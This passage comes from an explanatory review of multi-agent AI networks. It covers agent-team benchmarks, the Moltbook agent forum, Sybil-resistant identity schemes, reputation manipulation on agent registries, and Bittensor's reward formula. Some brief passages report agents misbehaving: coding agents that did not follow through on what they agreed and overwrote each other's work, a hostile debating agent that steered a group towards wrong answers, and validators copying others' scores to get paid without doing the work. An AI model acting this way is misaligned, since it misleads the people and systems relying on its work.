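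The theorem compares the information available in principle, but a model may use that information badly. When the researchers replaced 70% of the material with random words, the step-by-step team beat the single model. Adding irrelevant sentences did not have this effect. The theorem also assumes that one model can read everything, so it does not apply where owners keep their data private.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, found much bigger differences in both directions. They compared single agents with four team designs in 260 configurations, with the same tools, instructions and computing. Teams with an orchestrator improved financial analysis by 80.8% relative to a single agent, which is like going from a score of 40% to 72%. Agents that talked directly to each other did 9.2% better at web browsing. But on a planning task set in a game, every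 team design did 39% to 70% worse.

The difference is whether the work divides cleanly. Agents can prepare the parts of a financial report separately, but each step of a plan depends on the one before. A team also amplified errors 17.2-fold when nobody checked its members' work, compared with 4.4-fold under an orchestrator. This is evidence against the loosest kinds of network, though any trusted checker might limit errors just as well.

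Adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of a task. If this threshold holds, single agents will outperform teams on more tasks as models improve, while teams will remain useful on the hardest problems. The researchers' formula picked the best design for 87% of new configurations, but it explained only about 37% of the variation in scores, so the 45% threshold is a rough guide.

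In web-development tests, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that token use per agent was lowest with about eight agents and rose in larger teams. *OpenCollab* (2026) reports that planned hand-offs between agents do not always take place. In some experiments, a team's score may therefore have nothing to do with how its members cooperate.

### Two developers, two agents, one program

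In most of these experiments, one person gave the whole team one job. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a test closer to a decentralised network, in which two agents work on the same software for different developers. In a simple example, one developer wants a list to ignore capital letters when sorting, and the other wants an option to sort in reverse. Both agents change the same line of code. Each change works alone, but the two conflict when somebody combines them.

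The researchers built 155 pairs of requests. In some, the requests clash over the same code, as in the sorting example. In others, the agents need to agree on how their parts connect, such as whether one part will send the other a list or a dictionary. It is possible to satisfy both developers in every pair. These are the success rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 of the pairs:

| How the agents worked | Clashing requests | Requests that must connect | Cost for clashing requests |
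|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, unaware of each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
| Two at once, with free messaging | 20% | 63% | 1.42 |
| Two at once, told to agree on each change first | 22% | 71% | 1.63 |

Six combinations of open-weight models and coding software showed the same drop. Their average fell from 60% to 19% on clashing requests and from 72% to 53% on requests that had to connect.

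Lack of coding ability explains little of this. In 58% of the failures on clashing requests, both agents' code passed its own tests, but no way of combining the two worked. The agents usually discussed the right things, but they read messages too late or didn't do what they had agreed to do. In some runs, each agent left the merging to the other.

When the researchers gave each agent the other developer's full request and told the agents to solve both together, success rose to 56% and 83%, close to the single agent's level. When the requests clashed, this approach cost 2.7 times as much as using one agent. It also requires both developers to reveal exactly what they want, which rival companies might refuse to do.

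Taking turns worked nearly as well and cost much less, but it doesn't scale, because in a group of 100 agents each would have to wait for the other 99. Agents also overwrote their predecessor's work in 30% of hand-offs when they could see the history of earlier edits, compared with 15% when they saw only the current code. They often mistook the other agent's changes for failed attempts at their own task.

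*CooperBench* (2026), an earlier benchmark with more than 600 tasks, likewise found that coding agents succeeded 30% less often on average when they worked together than when one agent did both jobs. Coding is also a favourable case because, as Reid and colleagues point out, agents work best where software can check the result and errors show up quickly. If two agents draft conflicting clauses in a contract, nobody may notice until the parties disagree about what the contract means.

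### Conformity and shared conventions

Conversation can also destroy the independence that makes voting useful. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi had five copies of a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, debate difficult multiple-choice questions for three rounds, which used as many tokens as about 22 separate answers. Voting used fewer tokens and scored 58.1%, compared with 56.7% for the debate, though the gap in scores is small enough to be chance. But all five debaters ended up agreeing on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent answers, so their agreement was often a misleading sign of reliability.

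A short formula shows when talking helps. Let p be the share of agents that are right, a the chance that a wrong agent becomes right during a round, and b the chance that a right agent becomes wrong. One round changes the share by

(1 − p)a − pb

which is positive only if p is below a / (a + b). Suppose a is 20% and b is 10%, so that agents are twice as likely to correct an error as to make a new one. The threshold is then about 67%. A group that starts at 50% rises to 55% after one round, but a group that starts at 80% falls to 76%. The formula assumes that the chances stay the same however many agents hold each view, which is unlikely in a real debate.

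Dispersed knowledge helps a group only if its agents share it, and in another of these experiments they rarely shared all of it. Five agents had to choose among four candidates. All of them saw four facts that favoured the wrong candidate, and each also saw two of the six facts that favoured the right one. A single model with all the facts chose correctly 92.5% of the time, but the debating group did so only 18.2% of the time, worse than guessing. Every agent mentioned all its private facts in just 6% of cases. A somewhat larger reasoning model scored 100% with all the facts and 0% when the facts were split among agents. Both models are far weaker than the current best, so stronger agents may share more.

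A hostile member can exploit the same weakness. In debate experiments by Amayuelas and colleagues in 2024, a single agent that argued persuasively for wrong answers cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points.

Following others is more useful when any shared choice will do, as with which side of the road to drive on. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli tested this in 2025 by pairing agents at random and rewarding them for picking the same name from a list. Each agent remembered only its own recent rounds, yet the whole population settled on one name without a leader. A minority that kept using a different name could later overturn the convention, so a few participants might gain influence over a network with no central authority. Also in 2025, Riedl found that agents in a group guessing game took complementary roles when their instructions gave them distinct personalities and told them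 to consider what the others might do.

### Moltbook

Moltbook let far more agents interact than any laboratory experiment had, and it gave them no common task. It opened on 28 January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum where only AI agents were supposed to post and humans could watch. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, and their owners installed a file of instructions to connect them. Each agent then regularly fetched a checklist from Moltbook's server and followed it, reading new posts and perhaps commenting or writing one.

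More than 150,000 agents registered on Moltbook within three days, according to *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026). They debated whether they were conscious, founded a crustacean-themed religion called Crustafarianism and published manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

The security company Wiz found that Moltbook had left its database open. The data showed that the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed at the time belonged to about 17,000 human accounts, or roughly 88 each. Owners could register more with a simple automated loop. The news site 404 Media found that the same flaw let people post as any agent, so nobody could be sure that an AI had written a given post.

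Li tried to use the timing of posts to tell agents acting on their own from those prompted by people. An agent that follows a schedule should post at fairly even intervals, whereas one that posts when a person tells it to should post at irregular intervals. For each account with at least five posts, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by the average gap. Of these 9,838 accounts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li took as a sign of an autonomous agent, and 54.8% scored above 1, which suggested human involvement. The rest were unclear. None of the six most famous episodes started with a clearly autonomous agent.

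The security breach also provided a check on the timing method, because Moltbook went offline for 44 hours and every agent needed new login details afterwards. Accounts with irregular timing came back first, which fits with a person actively using them. But the method probably undercounts autonomous agents, because an agent that posts at random on one in ten of its scheduled visits would score about 0.95 even if no human intervened. The score also had no significant relationship to whether an account's posts looked promotional or prompted.

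Researchers disagree about whether a society formed, largely because they measured different things. Zhang, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *Agents in the Wild*, searched nine days of posts for keywords and concluded that governance, trade, group identity and religion had emerged within three to five days. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, mapped the replies and found prominent hubs and clusters of agents, but few lasting exchanges. Keywords are weak evidence because agents can post about government without forming one. Even Zhang, Mei and colleagues describe an "illusion of sociality". Only 4.1% of the links between agents went both ways, and almost half the communities lasted less than an hour.

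Studies that looked more directly for relationships between agents found less evidence of them. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 1.3 million posts over 40 days and found that 91.4% of authors never returned to their own threads. Only 3.3% of interactions were mutual, compared with 22% to 60% on human platforms. The Decoder's *Moltbook's alleged AI civilization is just a massive void* describes a study of influence in which agents did not move towards the views of those they replied to or imitate popular posts. When the researchers planted 45 posts asking about influential users and notable posts, only five drew replies that named any, and most of those references were invalid.

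This doesn't show that agents can't form a society. The agents in the naming experiment remembered earlier rounds and had a reason to agree, whereas Zerhoudi and colleagues note that Moltbook's agents had no lasting memory between sessions and no goals of their own. Moltbook's agents did coordinate quickly where there was money to be made, and thousands of posts promoted new cryptocurrency tokens.

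Moltbook's agents responded strongly to the operator's instructions. New posting limits changed their behaviour immediately, but they ignored advice to upvote good posts until the operator made it a step in their checklist. The agents had thousands of independent owners, yet whoever edited that checklist could redirect most of the agents at once.

Moltbook's registrations kept growing, reaching a reported 2.6 million agents by 12 February, but only about 121,000 agents had ever posted by 9 March. Four accounts had at one point produced 32% of all comments, until the operator intervened and their share fell to 0.5%. A redesigned checklist halved the number of daily posts after 1 March, and Meta bought the platform later that month.

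## How agents establish whom they are dealing with

Moltbook could report 1.5 million agents with only about 17,000 owners because nothing limited how many agents an owner could register. Any open network has this weakness, and this allows Sybil attacks, in which one party poses as many to gain votes, reputation or rewards. Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) showed that a network can rule out these attacks only if a trusted authority checks identities, or under conditions that no large network meets.

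### Why one party can pose as many

Douceur argued that the only way for a network to check for itself that two strangers are separate parties is to set them a task that one party could not do alone. For example, the network could send each of them a puzzle that takes a laptop one minute and reject any answer that arrives later. The puzzle has to be easy enough for the weakest honest member, so a data centre with the power of a thousand laptops can solve a thousand puzzles in that minute and pass as a thousand members. The network also has to test everyone at once, because otherwise one laptop could answer for many invented members, one after another.

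Asking members to vouch for newcomers doesn't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs three sponsors, anyone who controls three identities can let in as many more as they want. Douceur concluded that a network with no authority would need members with nearly equal resources, tests that all members run at the same moment, and more sponsors per newcomer than there are dishonest parties in the whole system.

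Some network designers rely on an authority without realising it. A network that allows one member per internet address depends on the bodies that allocate addresses. If those bodies make addresses easier to get, one party can more easily pose as several members, even if the network's software hasn't changed.

A few parties can swing a vote by using false identities. Imagine 210 parties, ten of them hostile, in a network that stays safe while fewer than a third of its members are hostile. If each hostile party can pass as ten members, together they hold 100 of the 300 identities, which is a third. False identities can also distort rewards. If a network shares $1,000 equally among 100 participants, each gets $10, but one who registers 100 extra identities holds 101 of the 200 identities and collects $505.

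Douceur's result is about keeping out every false identity. A network can tolerate some of them if they are hard to create or gain their owner little, and most practical defences aim to make them so. About half of the papers reviewed in *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* either proposed a certifying authority or described the problem without solving it. An authority also has to ensure that each party gets exactly one identity, and Douceur gave no method for this.

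### Identifiers and signed credentials

A decentralised identifier (DID) is a name that its holder creates without needing anyone's permission. The agent's software generates two matching keys, a private one that it keeps secret and a public one that it publishes in a document attached to the name. A charity's agent can check that it has reached the right charting agent by sending it a random number to sign and return. Only the holder of the private key can produce that signature, and anyone with the public key can check it.

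This proves that the charity is dealing with the same keyholder as last time, but not who the keyholder is, how well they behave or how many other names they have. Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, sees the ease of creating identifiers as a strength, because an agent can start trading as soon as it exists, with no human sponsor. But an attacker can also create sixty identifiers in a moment. Xu's agents can also sign statements about themselves, such as which model they run, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the statement is true.

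A signed credential lets a third party vouch for an agent. An issuer, such as a professional body, checks that an agent belongs to a licensed accounting firm and signs a statement saying so. The agent shows it to a customer, whose software checks the signature and whether the issuer has since withdrawn the credential. The customer then knows what the issuer claimed when it signed, which is useful only if the issuer is careful and honest.

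Project NANDA, which began at MIT, builds its directory of agents around such credentials. In *Beyond DNS*, Raskar, Chari and colleagues (2025) propose that companies, consortia and certification bodies issue them and recognise one another's signatures. Some credentials would expire in under five minutes, so a stolen one would soon be useless. However, an agent would also lose these short-lived credentials within minutes if its issuer went offline. Mutual recognition also brings back Douceur's vouching problem, because one careless issuer can admit any number of false agents to the whole system.

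Looking up a credential can reveal who plans to deal with whom. NANDA therefore lets agents publish their details at a second address hosted by an independent party. This adds 30 to 60 milliseconds per lookup.

### Binding an agent to its principal

A network can also require each agent to show whom it works for (its principal). Someone first checks the principal's identity, and the principal then signs a statement that names the agent and lists its powers, such as permission to spend up to $500 on travel until Friday. A hotel's agent can verify this permission before it accepts a booking. The network can also recognise which agents share a principal and give them one vote between them.

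*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) lists threats that this kind of binding addresses, including an owner who disowns an agent's actions and an agent that spends beyond its budget. Binding is weaker against another threat the paper lists, a swarm of agents that each have a valid identity, because a company can register subsidiaries as separate principals and a person can pay others to lend their names. Binding also gives no evidence that an agent is competent.

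The main drawback is the loss of privacy, because if every agent carries its owner's name, shops and hotels can combine their records to track that person's dealings across the network. People who lack the right documents also cannot join. An issuer can reduce the privacy problem by confirming that it has checked the owner without revealing the name, and by giving the owner a different pseudonym on each network.

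Some designs do not identify agents at all. In *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, Rescorla and Barnes (2026) propose a way for websites to tell wanted automated visitors from unwanted ones, and limit how often they send requests, without tying a request to a specific sender. That is enough to prevent overload, but not to handle refunds, because a customer needs to know whom to ask for one.

### Proof of personhood

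Proof of personhood gives each human one credential, typically after a check that is hard to pass twice. World ID, for example, scans people's irises. A network can then count votes by person, no matter how many agents each person runs.

The credential proves that a unique person enrolled, but not that the same person still controls it. People can sell or rent out their credentials, and those who need the money most are the most likely to sell. The credential also doesn't measure the quality of an agent's work, as Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Anduin*, a study of reputation in agent markets. A company that gets all 5,000 of its employees to enrol has 5,000 votes, but a network that refuses to count companies leaves out many of the principals that agents work for.

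Well-designed software can hide which person used a credential, but someone still has to examine each person before issuing one. If that requires an iris scan, anyone who refuses or lives far from a scanner is excluded. The organisation that runs the scanners also gains power over who may join.

### Deposits

A network can make every identity cost money by requiring a deposit, without checking who anyone is. The deposit proves only that somebody had the money. If each identity requires $10, an attacker who creates sixty must put up $600. But if the attacker gets the money back after a month, the attack costs only $2.50 in lost interest, at a rate of 5% a year. Deposits therefore deter attackers mainly when the network can confiscate them, which requires a fair way to decide who has cheated.

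The size of a deposit is also hard to set. An attacker who stands to gain $10,000 will accept losing $600, while a student trying out a single agent may not have $10 to spare. Puzzles that consume computing power have the same drawback, since the rich can solve more of them. Ramji and colleagues add that deposits, puzzles and credentials all require both sides to agree on the arrangement before they trade.

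Xu suggests that agents with no money could put up their reputation instead, and lose it if they default. This works for an agent that would need years to rebuild its reputation, but not for one that can easily switch to a new identity, so the scheme still depends on making new identities hard to obtain.

### How reputation scores are computed and gamed

A reputation system collects reports of past dealings and turns them into a score that agents consult before dealing with a stranger. The simplest score is an average. Suppose a booking agent has cheated three honest partners, and each reports a bad dealing. Its owner then invents sixty identities, and each reports a good dealing. The agent's average score is then 60/63, or about 95% favourable.

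If the network counts each principal once, the sixty good reports become one, and the score falls to 1/4, or 25%. If it also ignores a principal's reports on its own agent, the score falls to zero. The arithmetic is simple, but the network must first detect that the sixty identities belong to one principal, which that principal will try to hide.

Using the median in place of the mean would not help here, because most of the reports are false. It does stop a cruder trick. If n ratings have an average of m, a single extra rating of

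(n + 1)t − nm

moves the average to any target t. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, applied this formula to ERC-8004, a set of blockchain registries for agents that accepts almost any number as a rating. Its most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought that down to zero.

Limiting ratings to 100 makes the attacker submit more of them. To lift the average from m to t then takes

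n(t − m) / (100 − t)

perfect ratings, rounded up. An agent with ten ratings that average 85 needs five more to reach 90. Most real agents have few ratings, and the median agent in the study needed only one.

Older peer-to-peer systems used a more careful method. EigenTrust, which Zhang and colleagues count among the classical reputation systems, gives more weight to reports from members who are themselves trusted. Each member divides its trust among those it has dealt with, and a member's score is

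tⱼ = Σᵢ cᵢⱼ tᵢ

where cᵢⱼ is the share of member i's trust that goes to member j, and tᵢ is member i's own score. The system recalculates the scores until they settle. A ring of invented members could still praise one another, so EigenTrust gives some trust in advance to a few chosen members. Whoever chooses them is a small central authority.

### What happened on an open blockchain registry

ERC-8004 went live on the Ethereum blockchain on 29 January 2026 and on the BNB Smart Chain and Base blockchains a few days later. One registry gives each agent an identity, and another collects feedback from the agent's customers. The design includes a third registry for independent checks of agents' work, but it was not in operation when Xiong and colleagues stopped collecting data on 13 May. They counted 173,473 registered agents.

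| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file that lists a service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as possible Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no feedback left after removing theirs | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of pushing an agent's score past 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

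Most registrations were placeholders. On Ethereum, 1% of the wallets held 58.5% of the agents, though some of these wallets belonged to platforms that register agents for their customers. The registry bars owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can get around the rule by opening another wallet. On each blockchain, at least 98.7% of the feedback records had neither proof of payment nor a link to a task to show that a real transaction had taken place.

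To find Sybils, Xiong and colleagues traced which wallet had first sent money to each reviewer, and grouped reviewers with a common source. A common source suggests Sybils but does not prove it, because a currency exchange that sends many customers their first coins could create the same pattern. Coordination is more likely in the largest groups, because their members moved from agent to agent and gave the same scores with the same labels.

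The scores would mean little even if every reviewer were honest, because the designers let users decide what a rating measures. The same registry field holds marks out of five, marks out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue figures, and a plain average mixes them together.

Xiong and colleagues could attribute only 70 cents in payments to the median agent on Base, but this was still 259 times the cost of manipulating its score. They recommend that each rating refer to a payment or task that others can verify, and that the registry limit the influence of each principal instead of each address.

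### Following the money

Ramji and colleagues tried to compute reputation from payments alone. They collected 66 million payments made over 157 days through x402, a system that lets software pay for a web service as part of the request. The payments totalled $6.1 million, and the median was one cent. Outside evaluators may charge a minimum of a dollar, so it makes no sense to pay one to check a one-cent job.

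The Anduin system starts from the services a buyer already pays. Suppose your agent has spent $4 with a translation service. Another customer of that service has spent $8 there and $8 with a charting service that your agent has never used. Anduin treats the payments as pipes, each as wide as the sum paid. The narrowest pipe limits how much trust can flow from your agent through the translation service and the other customer to the charting service, so the charting service scores 4.

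An attacker can invent customers who pay the attacker's own charting service, because the money comes back to the attacker. But to be connected to you, these false customers must also buy from the translation service. The score cannot exceed their total spending on translation, however many of them there are.

The researchers tested three versions of Anduin on 813 buyers who went on to try a new service. The best version ranked that service first for 22.8% of them. A common method, which counts how many of a buyer's fellow customers have used a service, did about as well, at 23.2%. But reaching the top of every buyer's list would cost an attacker $358 with the common method, compared with $8,259 with Anduin, which is 20% of everything those buyers had spent.

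Attacking a single big spender costs much less. The biggest buyer had spent $12,612, and an attacker could reach the top of its list for $291. The true cost may be even lower, because the attacker receives the translations it pays for and might be able to use or resell them. The guarantee also fails if the attacker runs a service the buyer already trusts. An attacker could earn that trust by selling honest translations for months, then use it to promote a fraudulent service. The test measured whether Anduin predicted buyers' choices, not whether buyers were happy with them.

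### Newcomers and agents that change

The designers of a reputation system have to decide how to treat agents with no record. If newcomers start with a decent score, an agent that has cheated its customers can return under a new name. But if they start with the lowest score, honest newcomers struggle to get the work they need to build a record. In Anduin, a new service has no rating until somebody in the buyer's circle of fellow customers pays for it. New buyers have no circle, so Ramji and colleagues suggest that they begin with a list of approved services, which somebody has to compile.

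An unknown agent can also earn trust through small jobs. A charity might give a new charting agent a $2 task first, check the result, and gradually assign larger ones. This limits the loss if the agent is a fraud, but it also slows down honest newcomers and favours owners who already have a trusted agent and can vouch for their next one.

An agent's long record may have been earned under a different model or owner. If the owner swaps the model for a cheaper one, the name, keys and score stay the same. The owner can also sell the identity, since ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens. The registry clears the payment address on transfer, but nothing in the design removes the feedback that the previous owner earned.

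Some processors can sign a statement of exactly which code they are running, so customers can see when it changes. This works for an owner who runs an open-weight model on their own machine, but not well for an agent that sends its questions to a commercial model, because the owner may not know when the provider changes it. Customers who know that the software has changed still have to guess whether it is better or worse. A network could require owners to declare changes and then give less weight to earlier reports, although this would punish owners for upgrading.

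### NANDA, Web Bot Auth and payment cards

NANDA splits its directory into two parts. A central index stores a record of at most 120 bytes for each agent, which points to a longer signed file called AgentFacts. The index rarely changes, while owners can update the longer file themselves whenever the agent moves or gains a new skill. *The Agentic Web* (Raskar and Gorskikh, 2026) describes how an owner lists an agent by filling in a web form. Messages from strangers then go to a message box, which checks the sender and filters out spam before the agent sees anything.

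The NANDA index was still small in March 2026. HOL, a company that connects registries, counted 104,504 agents across 15 registries in its *State of AI Agents* (2026). NANDA had 2,702 of them, while Fetch.ai's AgentVerse had 36,338. According to NANDA's *Technical Office Hours*, 15 universities and organisations host the index, so it could survive the loss of any one of them. Sign-in was less decentralised in the version that *Using the NANDA Index Architecture in Practice* (2025) describes, because it relied on Google accounts. *TessIndex* (2026) notes that NANDA does not fully define how to tie an agent to its owner or how to combine reports about its conduct.

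Many companies keep their own directory of agents. Microsoft's Entra Agent ID, for example, automatically lists agents that customers build with Microsoft's tools, as *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (2025) explains. An administrator can see them all in one place, but the directory does little to help outsiders identify an agent.

Web Bot Auth solves the narrower problem of showing websites which automated visitors are genuine. Bots have traditionally identified themselves with a line of text that anyone can copy. Under the draft standard, *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a bot's operator publishes its public keys at a fixed web address and signs every request. The website fetches the key and checks the signature.

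A valid signature identifies the operator, not the person the agent works for. The charter of the *Web Bot Auth* working group at the IETF, which sets many of the internet's technical standards, excludes reputation, exchanges between agents and the authentication of end users. *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out that a plain script can use the same key, so the signature does not show that an AI is involved either. The working group had planned to submit its main standards for approval in April 2026, but did not adopt this draft until 1 September.

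Companies began signing and checking agents' requests before the standard was finished. The guide *web-bot-auth* reports that OpenAI signs the requests of its Operator agent and that Amazon's cloud business, the hosting company Vercel and Cloudflare check signatures. Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, also has a category for "signed agents". Its *The age of agents* explains that the platform an agent runs on signs the agent's requests and that the agent must follow Cloudflare's policy. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* objects that this lets one company decide which agents get through. The objection has some force, because a key that anyone may publish under an open standard is of little use if Cloudflare ignores it.

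A payment card links an agent to a cardholder whom a bank has already checked. With a service like Mastercard's in Australia, a hotel therefore has good reason to accept a booking from an unknown agent, though the card doesn't prove that the agent understood its instructions. People without a card cannot take part, and banks can refuse anyone. Cards are also poorly suited to very small purchases. Xu cites a typical minimum fee of 30 cents, which is thirty times the median x402 payment.

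### Blockchains or certificate authorities

Websites already prove their identity with certificates. A certificate authority checks that an applicant controls a web address and signs a certificate for it, and browsers accept certificates from a list of authorities that the browser makers maintain. Agents could use the same system. It is cheap and familiar, and an authority can cancel a certificate after a theft. But Raskar and colleagues note that an ordinary certificate proves only that its holder controls the address, and gives no information about the agent's code or behaviour. Web addresses are cheap enough for an attacker to buy sixty, so an authority that wants to stop Sybil attacks also has to check the people or companies behind them.

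The case for a blockchain is that no single company can refuse a newcomer or quietly delete a bad review. Xu regards this as essential for agents that act without a human sponsor, since banks and certificate issuers expect legal documents. In *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) make a more modest case for a blockchain as a shared record of identities, permissions and payments for organisations that do not trust one another. They accept that it cannot show whether an agent's answer is correct.

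ERC-8004 shows that a permanent record is worth little when anyone can write to it for a fraction of a cent. Permanence also has disadvantages: a false accusation stays visible, competitors can study an agent's dealings, and no help desk can restore a lost key. Fees are another obstacle. Ramji and colleagues put the average cost of settling an x402 payment on a blockchain at 1.7 cents, more than the median payment.

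A group of companies that can agree on a few issuers has little need for a blockchain to establish identity. Even a record that is hard to rewrite doesn't require one, since public logs of website certificates already work without a blockchain. A blockchain is more useful to strangers who cannot agree on anyone to keep their payment history, and Anduin depends on such a history. A network can use ordinary issuers to confirm who the principals are and a blockchain to record what their agents paid. But it then has to decide which issuers to accept, and an issuer that can keep out Sybils can also keep out honest newcomers.

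## How open networks reward useful work and train shared models

After an open network establishes who its members are, it still needs a way to value their work. A company can check a contractor's work before paying for it, but nobody in an open network has that job. Instead, strangers judge the work of other strangers, and both groups want to be paid.

Some kinds of work are easy to verify. Filecoin, a network that pays people to store files, requires cryptographic proof that each file is still there. Other networks give the same calculation to several machines and compare the answers. Bittensor's *Yuma Consensus*, the technical description of how that network calculates pay, explains why these methods don't suit AI-generated content. Two good summaries of the same contract may not share a sentence, so somebody has to judge their quality, and that person can favour friends' work.

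Users of Steemit, a blogging platform that pays authors in tokens, vote on posts by hand. They can upvote their own posts, and other users can do little about it except downvote. Bittensor's participants produce far too much for people to read, so judges score it with software, and each judge sees only some of the work. Honest judges will often disagree, which makes favouritism hard to spot.

### How Bittensor calculates pay

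Bittensor consists of subnets, which are separate markets with their own tasks, such as generating images or predicting how proteins fold. *Common Risk Factors in Decentralized AI Subnets* (Maymin, 2026) reports 128 subnets in March 2026, each with up to 256 participants. A subnet's owner writes its scoring rules. Miners do the AI work, and validators send them tasks and score the results. Anyone who holds TAO, Bittensor's token, can commit it to a validator and share that validator's income. The total committed to a validator, called its stake, determines how much its scores count.

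If the network simply averaged the scores, a validator could pay its own miner by giving it full marks. Yuma Consensus limits this by using a median weighted by stake. Let wᵢⱼ be the score that validator i gives miner j, with each validator's scores adding up to 1, and let sᵢ be the validator's share of the subnet's stake. For each miner, the network finds cⱼ, the highest score that at least half of the stake supports. A validator supports a score if it gave the miner that much or more. The network cuts any higher score down to cⱼ, which Bittensor calls clipping, and adds up what is left:

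rⱼ = Σᵢ sᵢ · min(wᵢⱼ, cⱼ)

Miner j then receives the fraction rⱼ / Σₖ rₖ of the miners' pay. The calculation runs every 360 blocks of the blockchain, or about 72 minutes.

Suppose validators X and Y honestly score miners A and B, while validator Z gives its full score to its own miner, C:

| | Stake | Miner A | Miner B | Miner C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score from X | 40% | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Score from Y | 35% | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
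| Score from Z | 25% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Highest score that half the stake supports | | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Total after clipping | | 0.375 | 0.300 | 0 |
| Share of miners' pay | | 56% | 44% | 0% |

Only X, with 40% of the stake, supports a score of 0.6 for A. X and Y together hold 75% and both support 0.5, so the network cuts X's score for A to 0.5. Only Z scores C above zero, so C earns nothing. Under a plain average, C would have earned 25% of the pay.

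If Z's stake rises to 55%, leaving X with 24% and Y with 21%, Z alone holds more than half. The highest supported score is then 1 for C and 0 for both A and B, so C gets all of the pay. C's share of the pay would jump from zero to 100% as Z's stake rose from 49% to 51%.

Validators also earn more when others agree with them. Each holds a "bond" in each miner, which at the default setting is

bᵢⱼ = sᵢ · min(wᵢⱼ, cⱼ) / rⱼ

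For each miner, the network sets aside an amount equal to that miner's pay and divides it among the validators. A validator's share of that amount is its bond in the miner. In the first version of the example, X receives 53% of the validators' money, Y receives 47% and Z receives nothing. Bonds typically move only 10% of the way to their new value each round, so a sudden change in scores brings little immediate profit.

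Until October 2026, 18% of a subnet's rewards went to its owner, 41% to miners, and 41% to validators and the people who had committed tokens to them. From $1,000 of rewards, the owner in the example would get $180, miner A $228, miner B $182, validator X $219 and validator Y $191.

Weighting votes by stake protects against Sybil attacks, since Z would still have 25% of the vote if it split its tokens among a hundred false identities. But this protection holds only while the owners of most of the stake are honest. The rule also measures agreement rather than quality, so if X and Y both mistake confident nonsense for good work, the network pays for it. If X is the first to notice an excellent new miner, clipping removes the high score X gave it, and at the default setting X gains no bond. Bittensor acknowledges that the full penalty may be undesirable for this reason and lets subnet owners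 lower it.

An attacker may not need half the stake at the start, because participants can add their pay to their stake. Bittensor simulated subnets with 512 participants to see when honest validators would keep a 60% share. If these validators all gave a miner the same score, their miners had to do 60% of the useful work to maintain that share. If their scores varied by 40% of the average, their miners had to do 73%. A coalition with 40% of the stake could therefore gain a majority over time while doing roughly 30% of the useful work. Bittensor reports that scores typically vary by 20% to 40%.

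### Who held the stake

*Bittensor Protocol* (July 2025), by Lui and Sun, examines how stake in Bittensor is actually distributed. Both work at FLock.io, another decentralised AI project, so they have an interest in how Bittensor compares. They collected 6.7 million daily records from all 64 subnets active at the time, covering 121,567 wallets from March 2023 to 12 February 2025.

In the median subnet, the richest 1% of wallets held about 90% of the stake. The richest 1% held less than half in only three subnets. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held a majority of the stake, so a handful of people could have done what Z does in the second version of the example. Larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

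These figures somewhat overstate the problem because most of the wallets belonged to miners, who need no stake to get paid under the formula. Including them makes the holders of stake look like a smaller minority. But even among validators, the richest 1% held a median of 66% of the stake. A small group could therefore have taken control of many subnets, though the figures don't show that any group did.

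Lui and Sun also found that rewards followed stake far more closely than performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. The correlation between stake and rewards was 0.80 to 0.95 for validators and 0.50 to 0.80 for miners. The correlation between performance and rewards was about 0.50 for validators and 0.10 to 0.30 for miners.

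The results for miners are weaker evidence than they look. Bittensor's formula doesn't use a miner's own stake, so miners' stake and pay may be linked only because well-paid miners keep their earnings in the network. Lui and Sun measure a miner's performance by its trust, which Bittensor defines as the fraction of the miner's score left after clipping. In the example, A and B both have a trust of about 0.90, although A earns more. If every validator gave a miner the same mediocre score, that miner would have perfect trust and low pay. The low correlation between trust and pay therefore doesn't show that Bittensor fails to reward good work, and these records don't measure how good the work was.

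Lui and Sun propose capping the stake counted for each wallet to make a takeover harder. The network would ignore any stake a wallet held above the 88th percentile. When they applied the cap to the historical data, the share of wallets needed for a majority rose from 1% or 2% to around 20%.

However, a cap on each wallet brings back the Sybil problem that counting by stake had avoided. Someone with ten times the permitted stake could spread it over ten wallets and lose nothing. The historical test could not capture this, because wallet owners at the time had no reason to split their holdings. To enforce the cap, Bittensor would have to know which wallets have the same owner, but its participants are anonymous.

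### Copying other validators' scores

Bittensor publishes validators' scores for miners so that everyone can check the payments. A validator can therefore avoid the work of scoring miners properly by submitting scores similar to those of other validators. Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem* describes this form of free-riding. Because the network pays validators for agreeing with each other, the copier gets paid as if it had done the work. It may even earn more than an honest validator, whose own measurements sometimes differ from the median.

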